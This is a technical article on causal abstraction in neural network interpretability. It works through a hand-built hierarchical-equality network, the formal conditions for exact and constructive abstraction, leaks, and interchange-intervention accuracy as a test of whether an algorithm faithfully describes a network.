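# When a high-level description of a neural network faithfully stands in for its computation

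## Networks, algorithms and interventions

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds them up and passes on the result. A training procedure usually sets the weights, so no programmer decides what the intermediate numbers stand for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the insides of trained networks, propose a simpler algorithm and argue that the network runs it. The algorithm can match every output they have checked and still misdescribe how the network produces them. It is faithful only if it also correctly predicts the effects of changing something inside the network. Causal abstraction is the relation between network and algorithm that defines this requirement precisely.

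Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers in one sense already have the complete causal story of a network at the lowest level, down to each multiplication. In that form, the story doesn't help a human reader. Researchers are then tempted to tell a "just-so" story that is easy to follow but has no connection to the network's internal workings.

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system: what it computes and why (computational theory), the steps by which it does so (representation and algorithm), and the physical parts that carry out those steps (implementation). His example in *Representing Visual Information* is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The transform itself belongs to the computational theory, while the fast Fourier transform and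 the parallel methods of coherent optics are two different algorithms for it. Marr (1982), in *Vision*, grants that the algorithm depends on the hardware as well as on the task. In a neural network, the function from inputs to outputs belongs to the top level and the weights to the bottom. A claim that the network runs a particular algorithm belongs to the middle level, and someone can know the function and the weights perfectly without knowing whether that claim is true.

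### Causal models

To compare a network with an algorithm, one needs to write both in the same form. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a small logic circuit as their example. It has four inputs, A1 to A4, each of them 0 or 1, and three further variables:

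```
B1 = 1 if A1 equals A2, otherwise 0
B2 = 1 if A3 equals A4, otherwise 0
C  = 1 if B1 equals B2, otherwise 0
```

Psychologists call this task hierarchical equality. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but experiments suggest that pigeons cannot. The circuit uses the obvious method of judging each pair and then comparing the judgements.

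We run the model by setting its inputs and then applying its rules in order. On the input (1, 0, 0, 1), the two values in each pair differ, so B1 = 0, B2 = 0 and C = 1.

An intervention forces a variable to a chosen value and lets everything after it run as usual. Formally, a constant replaces the variable's rule. Force B2 to 1 on the same input, and C becomes 0, although A3 and A4 still differ. Nobody who merely watched the circuit run would ever see that combination, because B2 normally follows its inputs. Forcing it separates what B2 does from what the causes of B2 do. (Supplying an input is itself an intervention, since it overrides whatever default values the input variables have.)

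A neural network is already a causal model, with neurons as its variables and weighted sums as its rules. It is easier to study than a brain, where neuroscientists can record from and stimulate only a small part at a time, or an economy, which economists cannot rerun. Researchers can read every variable in a network exactly and set any of them to any value, and Geiger and colleagues note that the only limit is how much computing the analysis takes. Researchers can therefore test claims about what happens inside a network with experiments that are mostly impossible on brains.

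### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger and colleagues pair their circuit with a hand-built network of thirteen neurons: four inputs X1 to X4, a first hidden layer H1 to H4, a second hidden layer K1 to K4, and one output Y. Every neuron after the inputs applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The coefficients below are the weights, and any connection not shown has weight 0.

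```
H1 = ReLU(X1 − X2)        K1 = ReLU(H1 + H2 − H3 − H4)
H2 = ReLU(X2 − X1)        K2 = ReLU(H3 + H4 − H1 − H2)
H3 = ReLU(X3 − X4)        K3 = ReLU(H1 + H2)
H4 = ReLU(X4 − X3)        K4 = ReLU(H3 + H4)

Y = ReLU(K1 + K2 − 0.99·K3 − 0.99·K4)
```

The output needs a reading rule: Y = 0 counts as C = 1, and any positive Y counts as C = 0.

For the input (1, 0, 0, 1), the first hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 1). K1 and K2 are both 0, because the two sides cancel, while K3 and K4 are both 1. The final sum is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0, so C = 1, as in the circuit. Changing the third input gives (1, 0, 1, 1). The first hidden layer is then (1, 0, 0, 0), the second is (1, 0, 1, 0), and Y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Since Y is positive, C = 0, again matching the circuit.

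The last two weights are −0.99, although a text version of the paper shows them as 0.99. With positive weights, (1, 0, 0, 1) would give Y = 1.98 and the wrong answer, as would the three other inputs on which both pairs differ. The output formula for a larger network of the same design in *Causal Abstraction* confirms that the weights are negative, because it subtracts each pair's difference, multiplied by 1 − ε for some small ε. In the thirteen-neuron network, ε is 0.01.

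The sum H1 + H2 is the size of the difference between X1 and X2, and H3 + H4 is the size of the difference between the other pair. The second hidden layer depends only on these two sums. The sixteen binary inputs therefore fall into four cases of four inputs each.

| First pair | Second pair | B1, B2 | C | K1 to K4 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| same | different | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 |
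| different | same | 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 |
| different | different | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |

The network and the circuit therefore give the same output on every input. The claim that the network runs the circuit also requires matching neurons to the circuit's variables. H1 and H2 together correspond to B1, and H3 and H4 together correspond to B2. Equal values in a pair of neurons mean "same", and unequal values mean "different". The K neurons have no counterpart in the circuit, which skips that step.

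This assignment yields predictions that the table of outputs does not. On the input (1, 0, 0, 1), forcing B2 to 1 changed the circuit's answer to C = 0. The corresponding intervention in the network holds H3 and H4 at 0, their values when the second pair matches. The second hidden layer becomes (1, 0, 1, 0), Y rises to 0.01, and the network's answer also changes to C = 0. One such agreement proves little, and the formal condition for an exact match requires agreement for every intervention in a stated set.

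### The same answers by another route

A second network solves the task by working as a lookup table. It has sixteen hidden neurons, each of which detects one of the possible inputs. The detector for (1, 0, 0, 1), for instance, computes ReLU(X1 − X2 − X3 + X4 − 1), which is 1 on that input and 0 on the other fifteen. The output neuron adds up the eight detectors whose inputs should give C = 0. On every binary input, this network gives the same answer as the thirteen-neuron network.

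The network has no part that plays the role of B1, at least if a part means a group of neurons. Suppose one group of detectors stood for B1 and a separate group stood for B2. Only one detector is on at a time. When it lies outside the B1 group, every detector in that group is at 0, and this state can stand for only one value of B1. The B1 group must therefore contain all eight detectors for the other value. By the same reasoning, the B2 group must contain all eight detectors for one of the values of B2. Those two sets of eight always share four detectors, so the groups cannot be separate. It is therefore impossible to change the verdict on one pair without changing the verdict on the other.

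A variable can agree with B1 on every input and still play no part in computing the answer. Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit for the same task, in which D1 records whether the first pair matches, D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D2. D1 equals B1 on every input, but forcing D1 to the opposite value does not change C, because nothing downstream depends on D1. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares such unused information to the ripples made by throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not use the word.

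Large models raise the same problem, but they have too many possible inputs to list, unlike the network with sixteen. Millière and Buckner recount a 2023 case involving GPT-3, now an old language model. Kosinski found that it did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories that test whether the reader can track another person's false belief. Ullman then made small changes to such stories without changing the inference they required, and performance dropped sharply. A child and a model can give the same answers to the original stories for different reasons, and we can't identify those reasons from the scores.

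If the inputs are known in advance and only the answers count, the lookup network is as good as the other one. The difference between the networks matters when we want to predict what they will do on new inputs. On the input (2, 2, 2, 2), both pairs match, so the right answer is C = 1. The thirteen-neuron network gives this answer because all its differences are 0. In the lookup network, several detectors switch on at once, including the one for (1, 1, 1, 0), and the output is C = 0. Someone who had described both networks as "compares the pairs, then compares the results" would have predicted the first output correctly and been wrong about the second. Geiger and colleagues consider this kind of prediction central to a good explanation because we only ever observe a small sample of a system's behaviour. They cite work by Huang and others in 2025 in which locating causally meaningful variables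 helped predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

People who want to edit a model depend on the description more directly. An editor can make the thirteen-neuron network ignore the second pair and report only whether the first pair matches just by holding H3 and H4 at 0, and the description identifies these as the neurons to change. In the lookup network, the description doesn't identify any neurons to change for this edit, so the editor would have to revise the table entry by entry.

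Auditing is harder because an auditor may have to say whether a piece of information ever influences the answers, even in cases nobody has run. Suppose a lender's network uses the applicant's postcode through a route missing from the official description, and this affects the answer only for rare combinations of income and age. The test cases may include no such combination, and an auditor who trusts the description has no reason to look for one.

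### Leaks

A leak is a difference inside the neural network that the description ignores but that changes something the description predicts. The postcode route is an example. The word comes from software, via the blog essay *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002). Its main example is TCP, the protocol that gives internet programs reliable delivery over a computer network that loses and garbles data. Programmers can mostly ignore the unreliable network, but if the cable is cut, no message arrives. Another example is the database language SQL, in which two logically equivalent queries return the same rows although one may take thousands of times longer. This difference in time is a leak only if the description predicts how long queries take as well as which rows they return.

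A description can ignore some details of a network and still be faithful, and one that ignored nothing would be no simpler than the network. For example, the circuit does not distinguish H1 = 1, H2 = 0 from H1 = 0, H2 = 1, since both mean that the members of the first pair differ. Omitting this distinction is harmless because later neurons depend only on the sum of H1 and H2.

The circuit also ignores how large a difference is, but the size can change the network's answer once the inputs can be any numbers. For the input (1, 0, 0.004, 0), both pairs differ, so the circuit gives C = 1. In the network, K1 is 0.996, K3 is 1 and K4 is 0.004, which makes Y about 0.002. Because Y is positive, the network gives C = 0. In general, the network gives the wrong answer whenever both differences are above zero and one is less than 1/199 of the other.

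The two weights of −0.99 keep this leak small. If they were 0, the network would still get all sixteen binary inputs right, but it would give a wrong answer for any two unequal differences that are both above zero, such as 1 and 0.5. Moving the weights closer to −1 shrinks the leak further, but it also shrinks the output of 0.01 that signals C = 0. At exactly −1 that signal disappears, and the network gives C = 1 for every input. According to the essay's "law", all non-trivial abstractions leak to some degree. This is a good rule of thumb for software, but it is not a theorem. The circuit describes this network without any leak when the inputs are binary and hidden neurons are forced only to values that such inputs produce, because every difference is then either 0 or 1.

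## Stating the claim: the condition for an exact abstraction

### One step without interventions

The definition of an exact match has to cover interventions, but a single undisturbed step of computation already contains its core. Let f be that step, which takes each low-level state s to the next state f(s). In a neural network, f can be one layer or several in a row. A state map τ translates the network's states into states of the algorithm. The algorithm describes the step correctly if it has a rule g such that, for every state s,

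```
τ(f(s)) = g(τ(s))
```

Computing and then translating must give the same result as translating and then computing.

Such a rule exists exactly when τ satisfies closure, meaning that whenever two states have equal values under τ, their successors do too. In symbols, τ(s) = τ(s′) must imply τ(f(s)) = τ(f(s′)).

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose g exists and τ(s) = τ(s′). Then τ(f(s)) = g(τ(s)) = g(τ(s′)) = τ(f(s′)), which is closure. Now suppose closure holds. For each high-level state a that τ reaches, pick any s with τ(s) = a and define g(a) as τ(f(s)). Another choice of s would give the same value, by closure, so g is well defined and satisfies the equation. No other rule on those states would do. (If the successors belong to a different layer, they have a state map of their own, and the proof does not change.)

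Once we have chosen τ, at most one high-level rule can match the network. In the equality network, τ maps the first hidden layer to B1 and B2, and the remaining layers compute the output, which we read as C. If the inputs can be arbitrary numbers, (1, 0, 1, 0) and the leaking input (1, 0, 0.004, 0) both give B1 = B2 = 0 but different values of C. Such a leak is a failure of closure, because no rule, whether "equal" or any other, can compute C from B1 and B2 on both inputs.

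The same condition is called lumpability in the theory of Markov chains, which are processes that jump at random between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Suppose tomorrow's weather depends only on whether today brings sun, drizzle or a downpour, and we want to merge the last two into "wet". If sun is equally likely after drizzle and after a downpour, the merged process is also a Markov chain, no matter how often drizzle turns into a downpour. But if the probability of sun is a half after drizzle and a fifth after a downpour, the forecast after a wet day depends on which kind of wet day it was, and the merged state doesn't record that. In general, a chain is lumpable if all the states in a group have the same total probability of jumping into each group. A deterministic step f is the case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

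Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, connect their account of closure to lumpable time series. (This Geiger is Bernhard Geiger, not the co-author of the equality network.) They ask when a large-scale process runs independently of small-scale details, as the command c = a + b runs independently of the electrons in the computer. A process is informationally closed if the small-scale details do not improve predictions of its future. It is causally closed if interventions on large-scale variables are enough to guarantee large-scale outcomes. They define computational closure using machines in which each state groups all the pasts that lead to the same predictions. According to *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the subject, Rosas and colleagues proved that informational and causal closure are equivalent and that both are more restrictive than computational closure.

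Even given the equivalence, someone who can predict a system may still need a separate theory of interventions. Rosas and colleagues say that their predictive states support claims about what would have happened only if we observe the whole system, or if interventions leave its conditional probabilities intact. We can observe a neural network completely, but interventions can put it into states that it never enters by itself, and they can change one part of a state while leaving the rest alone.

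### Adding interventions

A state map alone does not determine which interventions correspond. In the earlier circuit, D1 records whether the first pair matches, D2 computes the final answer from all four inputs, and C copies D2. Geiger and colleagues show that one can translate this circuit's states into those of the original circuit by setting B1 to the value of D1, and B2 to 1 if D1 equals D2 and to 0 otherwise. On the input (1, 0, 0, 1), D1 = 0 and D2 = 1, which translates correctly into B1 = 0, B2 = 0 and C = 1.

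If we now force D1 to 1, C stays at 1 and the state translates into B1 = 1 and B2 = 1. Forcing B1 to 1 in the original circuit, however, leaves B2 at 0 and changes C to 0. The states translate properly, but forcing D1 is not the counterpart of forcing B1. We therefore need a second map, the intervention map ω, which takes each allowed intervention on the low-level model to an intervention on the algorithm.

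Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, introduced the definition on which later work builds. For models without randomness it requires, for every allowed low-level intervention i,

```
τ(Run(L under i)) = Run(H under ω(i))
```

where L is the low-level model, H is the high-level model, and Run gives the values of all the variables once the model has run. If the equation holds, H is an exact transformation of L. The original version includes random background factors and compares probability distributions over states instead of single states.

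The definition also puts two conditions on ω. Every intervention in the algorithm's list must have at least one low-level counterpart, so that every intervention we reason about can be carried out on the network. ω must also preserve order, meaning that if one intervention does everything another does and more, the same must be true of their translations. Exact transformations can be chained, so if an algorithm exactly transforms a network, and a simpler algorithm exactly transforms the first one, the simpler algorithm also exactly transforms the network.

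Their example of a failure comes from medicine. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and trials of diets that raised it gave contradictory results. According to the American Heart Association account that Rubenstein and colleagues cite, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. If one diet raises LDL and another raises HDL by the same amount, both raise total cholesterol equally but affect the heart differently. A model with total cholesterol as its only cause therefore can't predict the results of both diets.

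Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that exact transformation is too easy to satisfy. Suppose the only allowed intervention is to do nothing and the background factors always take the same values. Each model has just one run, and any two models, however unrelated, are exact transformations of each other. Their first fix is to require the models to match for every probability distribution over the background factors, so that nobody can make them agree by picking a convenient distribution.

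That repair does not rule out the next example. In the first model, X2 copies X1, and in the second, X1 and X2 are independent. Let the state map change nothing, and let ω translate "force X1 to 0" in the first model into "force both X1 and X2 to 0" in the second, and likewise for 1. If these are the only allowed interventions, the two models always agree, although X1 causes X2 only in the first. They agree because ω sets X2 directly in the second model to the value that X1 would give it in the first.

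Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ instead of letting the modeller choose it. To translate a low-level intervention, we take the states it leaves possible and apply τ to each. If the result is exactly the set of states that some high-level intervention leaves possible, that high-level intervention is the translation. Otherwise the low-level intervention has no translation, and the definition leaves it out. With the derived map, "force X1 to 0" can only translate into "force X1 to 0", so the trick fails. A τ-abstraction is a match that uses this derived map and a τ that reaches every high-level state, with a corresponding translation for the background factors.

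A strong abstraction must also provide a low-level counterpart for every intervention on the algorithm and match the low-level model on every low-level intervention that has a translation. Useful descriptions can fail to meet these requirements. For example, a 100 by 100 grid of black or white pixels can be described by the number of black pixels in its upper half and the number in its left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so if all 5,000 upper pixels are black, at least 2,500 left ones are too. We can set both counts together, within limits, but no intervention on the pixels sets one count without restricting the other.

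A second example is an object described by its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Setting the mass m to a positive value leaves every combination of energies possible, because the speed v and the height h can still vary. The derived map therefore translates setting the mass into no intervention at all, even though changing the mass changes both energies. The description works only if every intervention sets mass, speed and height together.

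### Matching part by part

Claims about neural networks usually match particular neurons to particular variables of an algorithm, as well as whole states to whole states. A constructive abstraction divides the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for the variables that have no counterpart in it. Each of the algorithm's variables has its own rule for translating the values in its group, and these rules together make up τ. Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstractions to be the most common kind in practice.

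Every constructive abstraction in their sense is strong. They conjectured that the converse holds, given "a few minor technical conditions" that they did not spell out. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. These examples show that a description can be a strong abstraction without any division of the network into parts, but whether they refute the conjecture depends on the unstated conditions.

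In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues generalise the framework to suit neural networks. They let τ and ω be partial, so some states and interventions may have no translation. They also allow interventions that edit a variable's rule without replacing it with a constant, such as forcing the tens digit of a number to 7 while the other digits come out as usual. Like ordinary interventions, edits to different targets must give the same result in any order, and a later edit to the same target must override the earlier one. "Flip the output" does not qualify, because flipping twice restores the original output instead of having the same effect as flipping once. The wider class of interventions matters when a network spreads one variable over many neurons and we must first change coordinates to isolate it.

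They also prove that every assignment of neurons to variables breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. In the equality network we first drop K1 to K4 by substituting their rules into the output. With p for H1 + H2 and q for H3 + H4, this gives

```
Y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99·(p + q))
```

Next we merge H1 and H2 into one variable whose values are pairs of numbers, and do the same with H3 and H4. Finally we merge values, so that the pair (0, 0) becomes "same", (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "different", and any positive Y becomes C = 0.

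In a network without loops, merging values is the only one of these operations that can make the abstraction inexact. When we drop a variable, we stop intervening on it, and when we merge variables, we always set them together, but both operations keep everything the remaining variables need. Merging values discards distinctions, so closure has to hold for the ones we discard. The cholesterol model can safely treat LDL and HDL as a pair, but it fails closure when it replaces the pair with its sum.

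### Checking the equality network

We can now verify the claim from the previous section. The state map leaves each binary input unchanged and sets B1 to 1 if H1 = H2, B2 to 1 if H3 = H4, and C to 1 if Y is 0. The intervention map covers interventions that set both neurons of a pair to values some input produces, namely (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). It translates (0, 0) into forcing the corresponding variable, B1 or B2, to 1, and the other two into forcing it to 0.

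There are sixteen inputs, and each of the two pairs is either left alone or held at one of three settings, which gives 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 cases. In every case, p is 0 when B1 = 1 and 1 when B1 = 0, and q is related to B2 in the same way. Y depends only on p and q, so the table of four cases in the previous section applies, and C = 1 exactly when B1 = B2, as the circuit's rule requires.

The pairs must also respond correctly to the inputs. H1 and H2 depend only on X1 and X2, and they are equal exactly when those inputs are equal. Forcing them does not change H3 and H4, just as forcing B1 does not change B2. Forcing Y needs no separate check, since no other neuron depends on it. Every variable therefore agrees in all 256 cases, so the circuit is a constructive abstraction of the network under these maps.

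Geiger and colleagues checked a larger hand-built network by computer. Each input consists of four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon, so there are 81 possible inputs. The researchers forced the hidden groups to values taken from runs on other inputs. Forcing both groups gives 81 × 81 × 81 = 531,441 combinations, and the network and the algorithm agreed in every case.

### Forcing a pair that never occurs

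The verification left out the pair (1, 1). No binary input produces it, because H1 is positive only if X1 is greater than X2, and H2 only if X2 is greater than X1. But we can still force both neurons to 1, and the pair then counts as "same" under the rule "B1 is 1 if H1 = H2".

Suppose the second pair of inputs matches, so that H3 = H4 = 0. In the circuit, B1 = 1 and B2 = 1, so the answer is C = 1. In the network, K1 = 2, K2 = 0, K3 = 2 and K4 = 0, so Y = 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the answer is C = 0. If the second pair differs, the circuit's answer is 0, but Y = 0 and the network's answer is 1. Keeping the equality rule therefore requires leaving τ undefined at (1, 1) and excluding the intervention that produces (1, 1) from the list.

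When Geiger and colleagues construct a state map for an experiment, they leave it undefined for every hidden value that no input produces. If an allowed intervention leads to an untranslatable state, the description fails. For example, if we could force H1 alone to 1, then on an input with X1 = 0 and X2 = 1, H2 would also be 1, and the network would reach the untranslatable state (1, 1). The restriction to interventions on whole groups rules this out.

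We could repair the rule by reading B1 as 1 only when H1 and H2 are both 0. The pair (1, 1) then means "different", and the network's answers are again correct in both cases. The two rules agree on all values that inputs produce, so we could not have chosen between them by experimenting only on those values. But the repaired rule also fails for some values. If we force H1 to 200 and H2 to 0 while the second pair differs, both rules give B1 = 0 and B2 = 0, so the circuit answers C = 1. The network computes Y = 199 − 198 − 0.99 = 0.01 and answers C = 0.

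A description is exact only relative to a stated set of inputs and interventions. To be complete, the claim that a network runs a particular circuit must specify that set, along with which neurons stand for which variables and how to read the variables' values from those neurons.

### A wrong algorithm that passes

Restricting the allowed cases kept a sensible description from failing because of a forced value that never occurs, but it can also let a bad description pass. Suppose a network has two inputs, P and Q. One hidden neuron copies P, a second copies Q, and the output copies the first hidden neuron, so the output depends only on P. Suppose also that the only possible inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

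Suppose the proposed algorithm is a simple chain in which a middle variable copies the input and the output copies the middle variable. The algorithm's input corresponds to Q, its middle variable to the first hidden neuron, and its output to the network's output. All three values agree on both permitted inputs, and forcing the middle variable to 0 or 1 changes the output in the same way in the network and the algorithm. The description therefore satisfies the formal condition, even though it identifies Q as the source of the output. On the input P = 1, Q = 0, the algorithm would predict 0, but the network would give 1.

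The equality network allows a less obvious version. We can cross the wires of the circuit, so that B1 checks the second pair of inputs and B2 checks the first, but leave B1 assigned to H1 and H2 and B2 to H3 and H4. The crossed circuit gives the right final answer on all sixteen inputs, because the order of the two results doesn't affect the comparison. If we permit only the four inputs in which the second pair repeats the first, such as (1, 0, 1, 0), the crossed circuit also passes every intervention on the hidden pairs, because checking either pair of inputs then gives the same result.

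With all sixteen inputs, one experiment shows that the crossed circuit doesn't match the network. On (1, 0, 1, 1), H3 and H4 are already 0, so holding them there leaves the network's output at C = 0. In the crossed circuit, the same intervention forces B2 to 1. B1 is also 1 because the second pair matches, so the output becomes C = 1.

The wrong algorithm is still right on the set of inputs for which it was claimed. This is enough to defend the definition, which guarantees agreement only in the stated cases. No definition of this kind could guarantee more, because for any description and any limited set of inputs, one can build a network that behaves as described on that set and differently elsewhere. Descriptions restricted to typical inputs can also be useful, as long as the restriction is stated with them. For example, "The output copies the common value of P and Q, provided that they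 are equal" is a true account of the small network.

The reply does not justify the statement that Q produces the output. That statement concerns what would happen if Q changed and P did not, and the permitted inputs exclude that comparison. The formal condition does not distinguish a restriction that removes irrelevant cases from one that removes the decisive experiment, so anyone judging the claim has to check which variables never vary separately under the restriction. A researcher who suspects such a pair can vary the two separately by running the network on artificial inputs, even if those inputs would never occur in use.

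### Looser and stricter conditions

Program analysts have long used a related method, abstract interpretation, which runs a program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. For example, an analysis that tracks only signs returns "negative" for the product of a negative and a positive number, but "unknown" for their sum, which can have either sign. Geiger and colleagues treat abstract interpretation as a special case of constructive abstraction in which each high-level variable corresponds to one low-level variable.

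In practice, analysts usually don't require equality, only that the abstract answer include every result that can occur. It may include others too. This is another way to deal with a leak. For the equality network with arbitrary numbers as inputs, an analysis given only that both pairs differ would return "C is 0 or 1", which is always true but rules nothing out. The circuit returns the more informative C = 1, which is occasionally false. An exact abstraction must be both specific and always correct, so it often needs a restricted set of cases.

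One can also check an algorithm stage by stage. Starting from the inputs, we can compare the translated states after each stage. Alternatively, we can take any state in front of a stage, including forced ones, and test that stage alone. If every stage passes the second test exactly, the whole computation does too, because the equations chain together: if τ₁(f₁(s)) = g₁(τ₀(s)) and τ₂(f₂(s)) = g₂(τ₁(s)), then τ₂(f₂(f₁(s))) = g₂(g₁(τ₀(s))). The first test is weaker because it covers only states that inputs produce. Testing stages separately also locates a fault, whereas a wrong final answer reveals only that there is one somewhere. (When the match is only approximate, small errors can build up from stage to stage.)

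*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) proposes a stricter, component-level condition. Ordinary constructive abstraction compares what the two models do under interventions. The component-level condition also requires each rule of the algorithm to correspond to a part of the network that leads from the matching inputs to the matching outputs. The thirteen-neuron network satisfies this for binary values if we use the repaired reading of B1 and B2, in which (1, 1) means "different". The rule for B1 corresponds to the neurons H1 and H2, which take input only from X1 and X2, and the rule for C corresponds to everything after the first hidden layer.

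A small change to the network separates the two conditions. Replace the rules for the first pair with these:

```
H1 = ReLU(2·X1 − 2·X2 + X3 − 1)
H2 = ReLU(2·X2 − 2·X1 + X3 − 1)
```

On binary inputs, both neurons are still 0 when X1 and X2 match. When they differ, one neuron is 1 or 2, depending on X3. Later layers give the same answer for 1 and 2, so the circuit remains a constructive abstraction. The component-level condition still fails because B1 depends on two inputs and the neurons assigned to it depend on three.

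The crossed circuit would also fail this condition, even on the four inputs where it passes every intervention, because no wiring leads from X3 and X4 to H1 and H2. But training rarely sets a weight to exactly 0, so a neuron in a trained layer typically takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. Taken literally, the condition would therefore rule out almost any algorithm whose variables depend on only some of the inputs, however well it predicted the effects of interventions. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions satisfy the condition.

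## Running the test: swapping internal values and finding where variables sit

We could check the equality network fully because it has only sixteen inputs and we knew in advance which values of H1 and H2 stand for "same". Researchers who suspect that part of a large trained model carries a variable can't list all the inputs, and they usually don't know which activations (the numbers that neurons pass on) stand for which value.

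An interchange intervention removes the second obstacle. We run the network on one input, the base, but set some internal part to the value it has on another input, the source. We don't need to know which pattern in H1 and H2 means "same", because any source whose first pair matches will produce it. Geiger and colleagues note that this operation is also called activation patching or resampling ablation.

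### The procedure

1. Write the algorithm as a causal model that gives an output for every input.
2. Pick a site, meaning the part of the network that supposedly carries one of the algorithm's variables.
3. Sample a base and a source from the intervention distribution, the stated rule for choosing test inputs and interventions.
4. Run both the network and the algorithm on the source, and record the value at the site and the value of the variable.
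5. Run both on the base, holding the site and the variable at the recorded values.
6. Compare the two outputs, and repeat with new pairs. The share of swaps after which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA.

In the equality network, suppose the site of the variable B1 is {H1, H2}. Let the base be (1, 0, 0, 1), where both pairs differ, and the source (1, 1, 0, 1), where the first pair matches. The source gives B1 = 1 and H1 = H2 = 0. If we run the circuit on the base with B1 set to 1, it compares 1 with B2 = 0 and outputs C = 0. The network, run on the base with H1 and H2 set to 0, outputs Y = 0.01, which also means C = 0.

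There are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of base and source, and the outputs agree on all of them, so IIA is 1. We could have predicted this from the earlier check, because it covered the only settings that sources supply: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Swapping both hidden pairs at once, each from its own source, gives 4,096 combinations, and the outputs agree on all of those too.

A single disagreement would have refuted the claim of an exact match. Geiger and colleagues point out that the intervention map of a constructive abstraction always covers the interchange interventions, since every value a source input produces has a high-level counterpart. An exact match therefore requires the network and the high-level model to agree on every swap.

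### Assigning B1 to the wrong neuron

Now suppose someone assigns B1 to H1 alone. The network and the circuit haven't changed, so they still give the same answer on all sixteen inputs, and ordinary accuracy is 100%. But swapping H1 leaves H2 at its base value, and this sometimes gives the wrong result. Only the first pairs of the two inputs matter for whether the swap works:

| Source's first pair | Base (0, 0) | Base (1, 1) | Base (1, 0) | Base (0, 1) |
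|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | agree | agree | agree | fail |
| (1, 1) | agree | agree | agree | fail |
| (1, 0) | agree | agree | agree | agree |
| (0, 1) | fail | fail | fail | agree |

With uniformly sampled binary inputs, all sixteen cells are equally likely, so IIA is 11/16, or about 69%.

H1 is positive only when X1 is greater than X2, so it is 0 for the pair (0, 1) even though the two values differ. This causes the three failures in the last row. The source's pair differs, which sets B1 to 0 in the circuit, but the swap sets H1 to 0 in the network. H2 is also 0 on those three bases, so the network proceeds as if the first pair matched. In the other two failures, the source's pair matches and the swap sets H1 to 0, but H2 is still 1 from the base (0, 1), so the network proceeds as if the pair differed.

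When the source is (1, 0) and the base is (0, 1), the swap gives H1 = H2 = 1, the combination that no input produces. The outputs still agree because later layers treat this combination as a difference.

A score of 69% is only 19 points above the 50% that a neuron with no influence on the output would get. In half of the sixteen cells, the source and the base have the same value of B1, so the swap should change nothing. A neuron with no influence would pass all eight of these and fail the other eight, for an IIA of 50%. *PLOT* (2026) therefore reports the two kinds of pair separately, on the grounds that mixing them makes the score hard to interpret. For H1 alone, the outputs agree in seven of the eight cells where the values of B1 match and in only four of the eight where they differ.

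The score also depends on the intervention distribution. All five failures involve the pair (0, 1), so if the sampled inputs never contain it, H1 alone scores 100%. The choice of swaps also matters. The crossed circuit, in which B1 checks the second pair of inputs and B2 the first, scores 100% if we always swap both hidden pairs from the same source, because the order of the two verdicts doesn't affect the comparison. It scores 50% if we swap only the first hidden pair.

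### Agreement on outputs only

An exact abstraction requires every variable to agree after an intervention, while IIA compares only the final outputs. Muratore and Mathis (2026) observe in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that IIA uses only the algorithm's answer after the swap, so the algorithm's variables and rules matter only insofar as they determine that answer.

An algorithm can pass this test even if it contains parts that the network lacks. Suppose we add a neuron to the equality network with all its weights at 0, and give the circuit a variable E that records whether X1 equals X3 but feeds into nothing. If we assign E to the idle neuron, swapping their values changes neither the network's output nor the circuit's, so IIA is still 1. But the neuron is 0 on every input, so no state map could read E from it. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Erik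 and co-authors compare several tests and call such additions "hallucinated circuits". In their extreme case, the network's output is constant, and any algorithm with the same constant output passes.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) write in *Interpretability at Scale* that an IIA of 100% positively identifies a correct causal structure in the network. This needs qualifying, because a variable hasn't really been tested if swapping it never changes the answer. Comparing intermediate values would catch E, but that requires the explicit state map that the swap was meant to make unnecessary.

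### Variables spread over several neurons

So far, the site has been a set of whole neurons. Training gives a network no reason to keep each variable in neurons of its own, and one neuron can contribute to several variables at once. But even in our hand-built network, B1 doesn't need two whole neurons. Consider these new coordinates for the first hidden pair:

```
u = (H1 + H2)/√2        v = (H1 − H2)/√2
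```

This is a rotation of the plane (with a reflection), so we can recover H1 and H2 from u and v. Later layers depend only on the sum H1 + H2, so u contains everything they use, while v shows which of the two is larger. If we swap only u and keep v from the base, IIA is 1. B1 therefore lies along a single direction in the plane, even though swapping only H1 or only H2 gives an IIA of 11/16.

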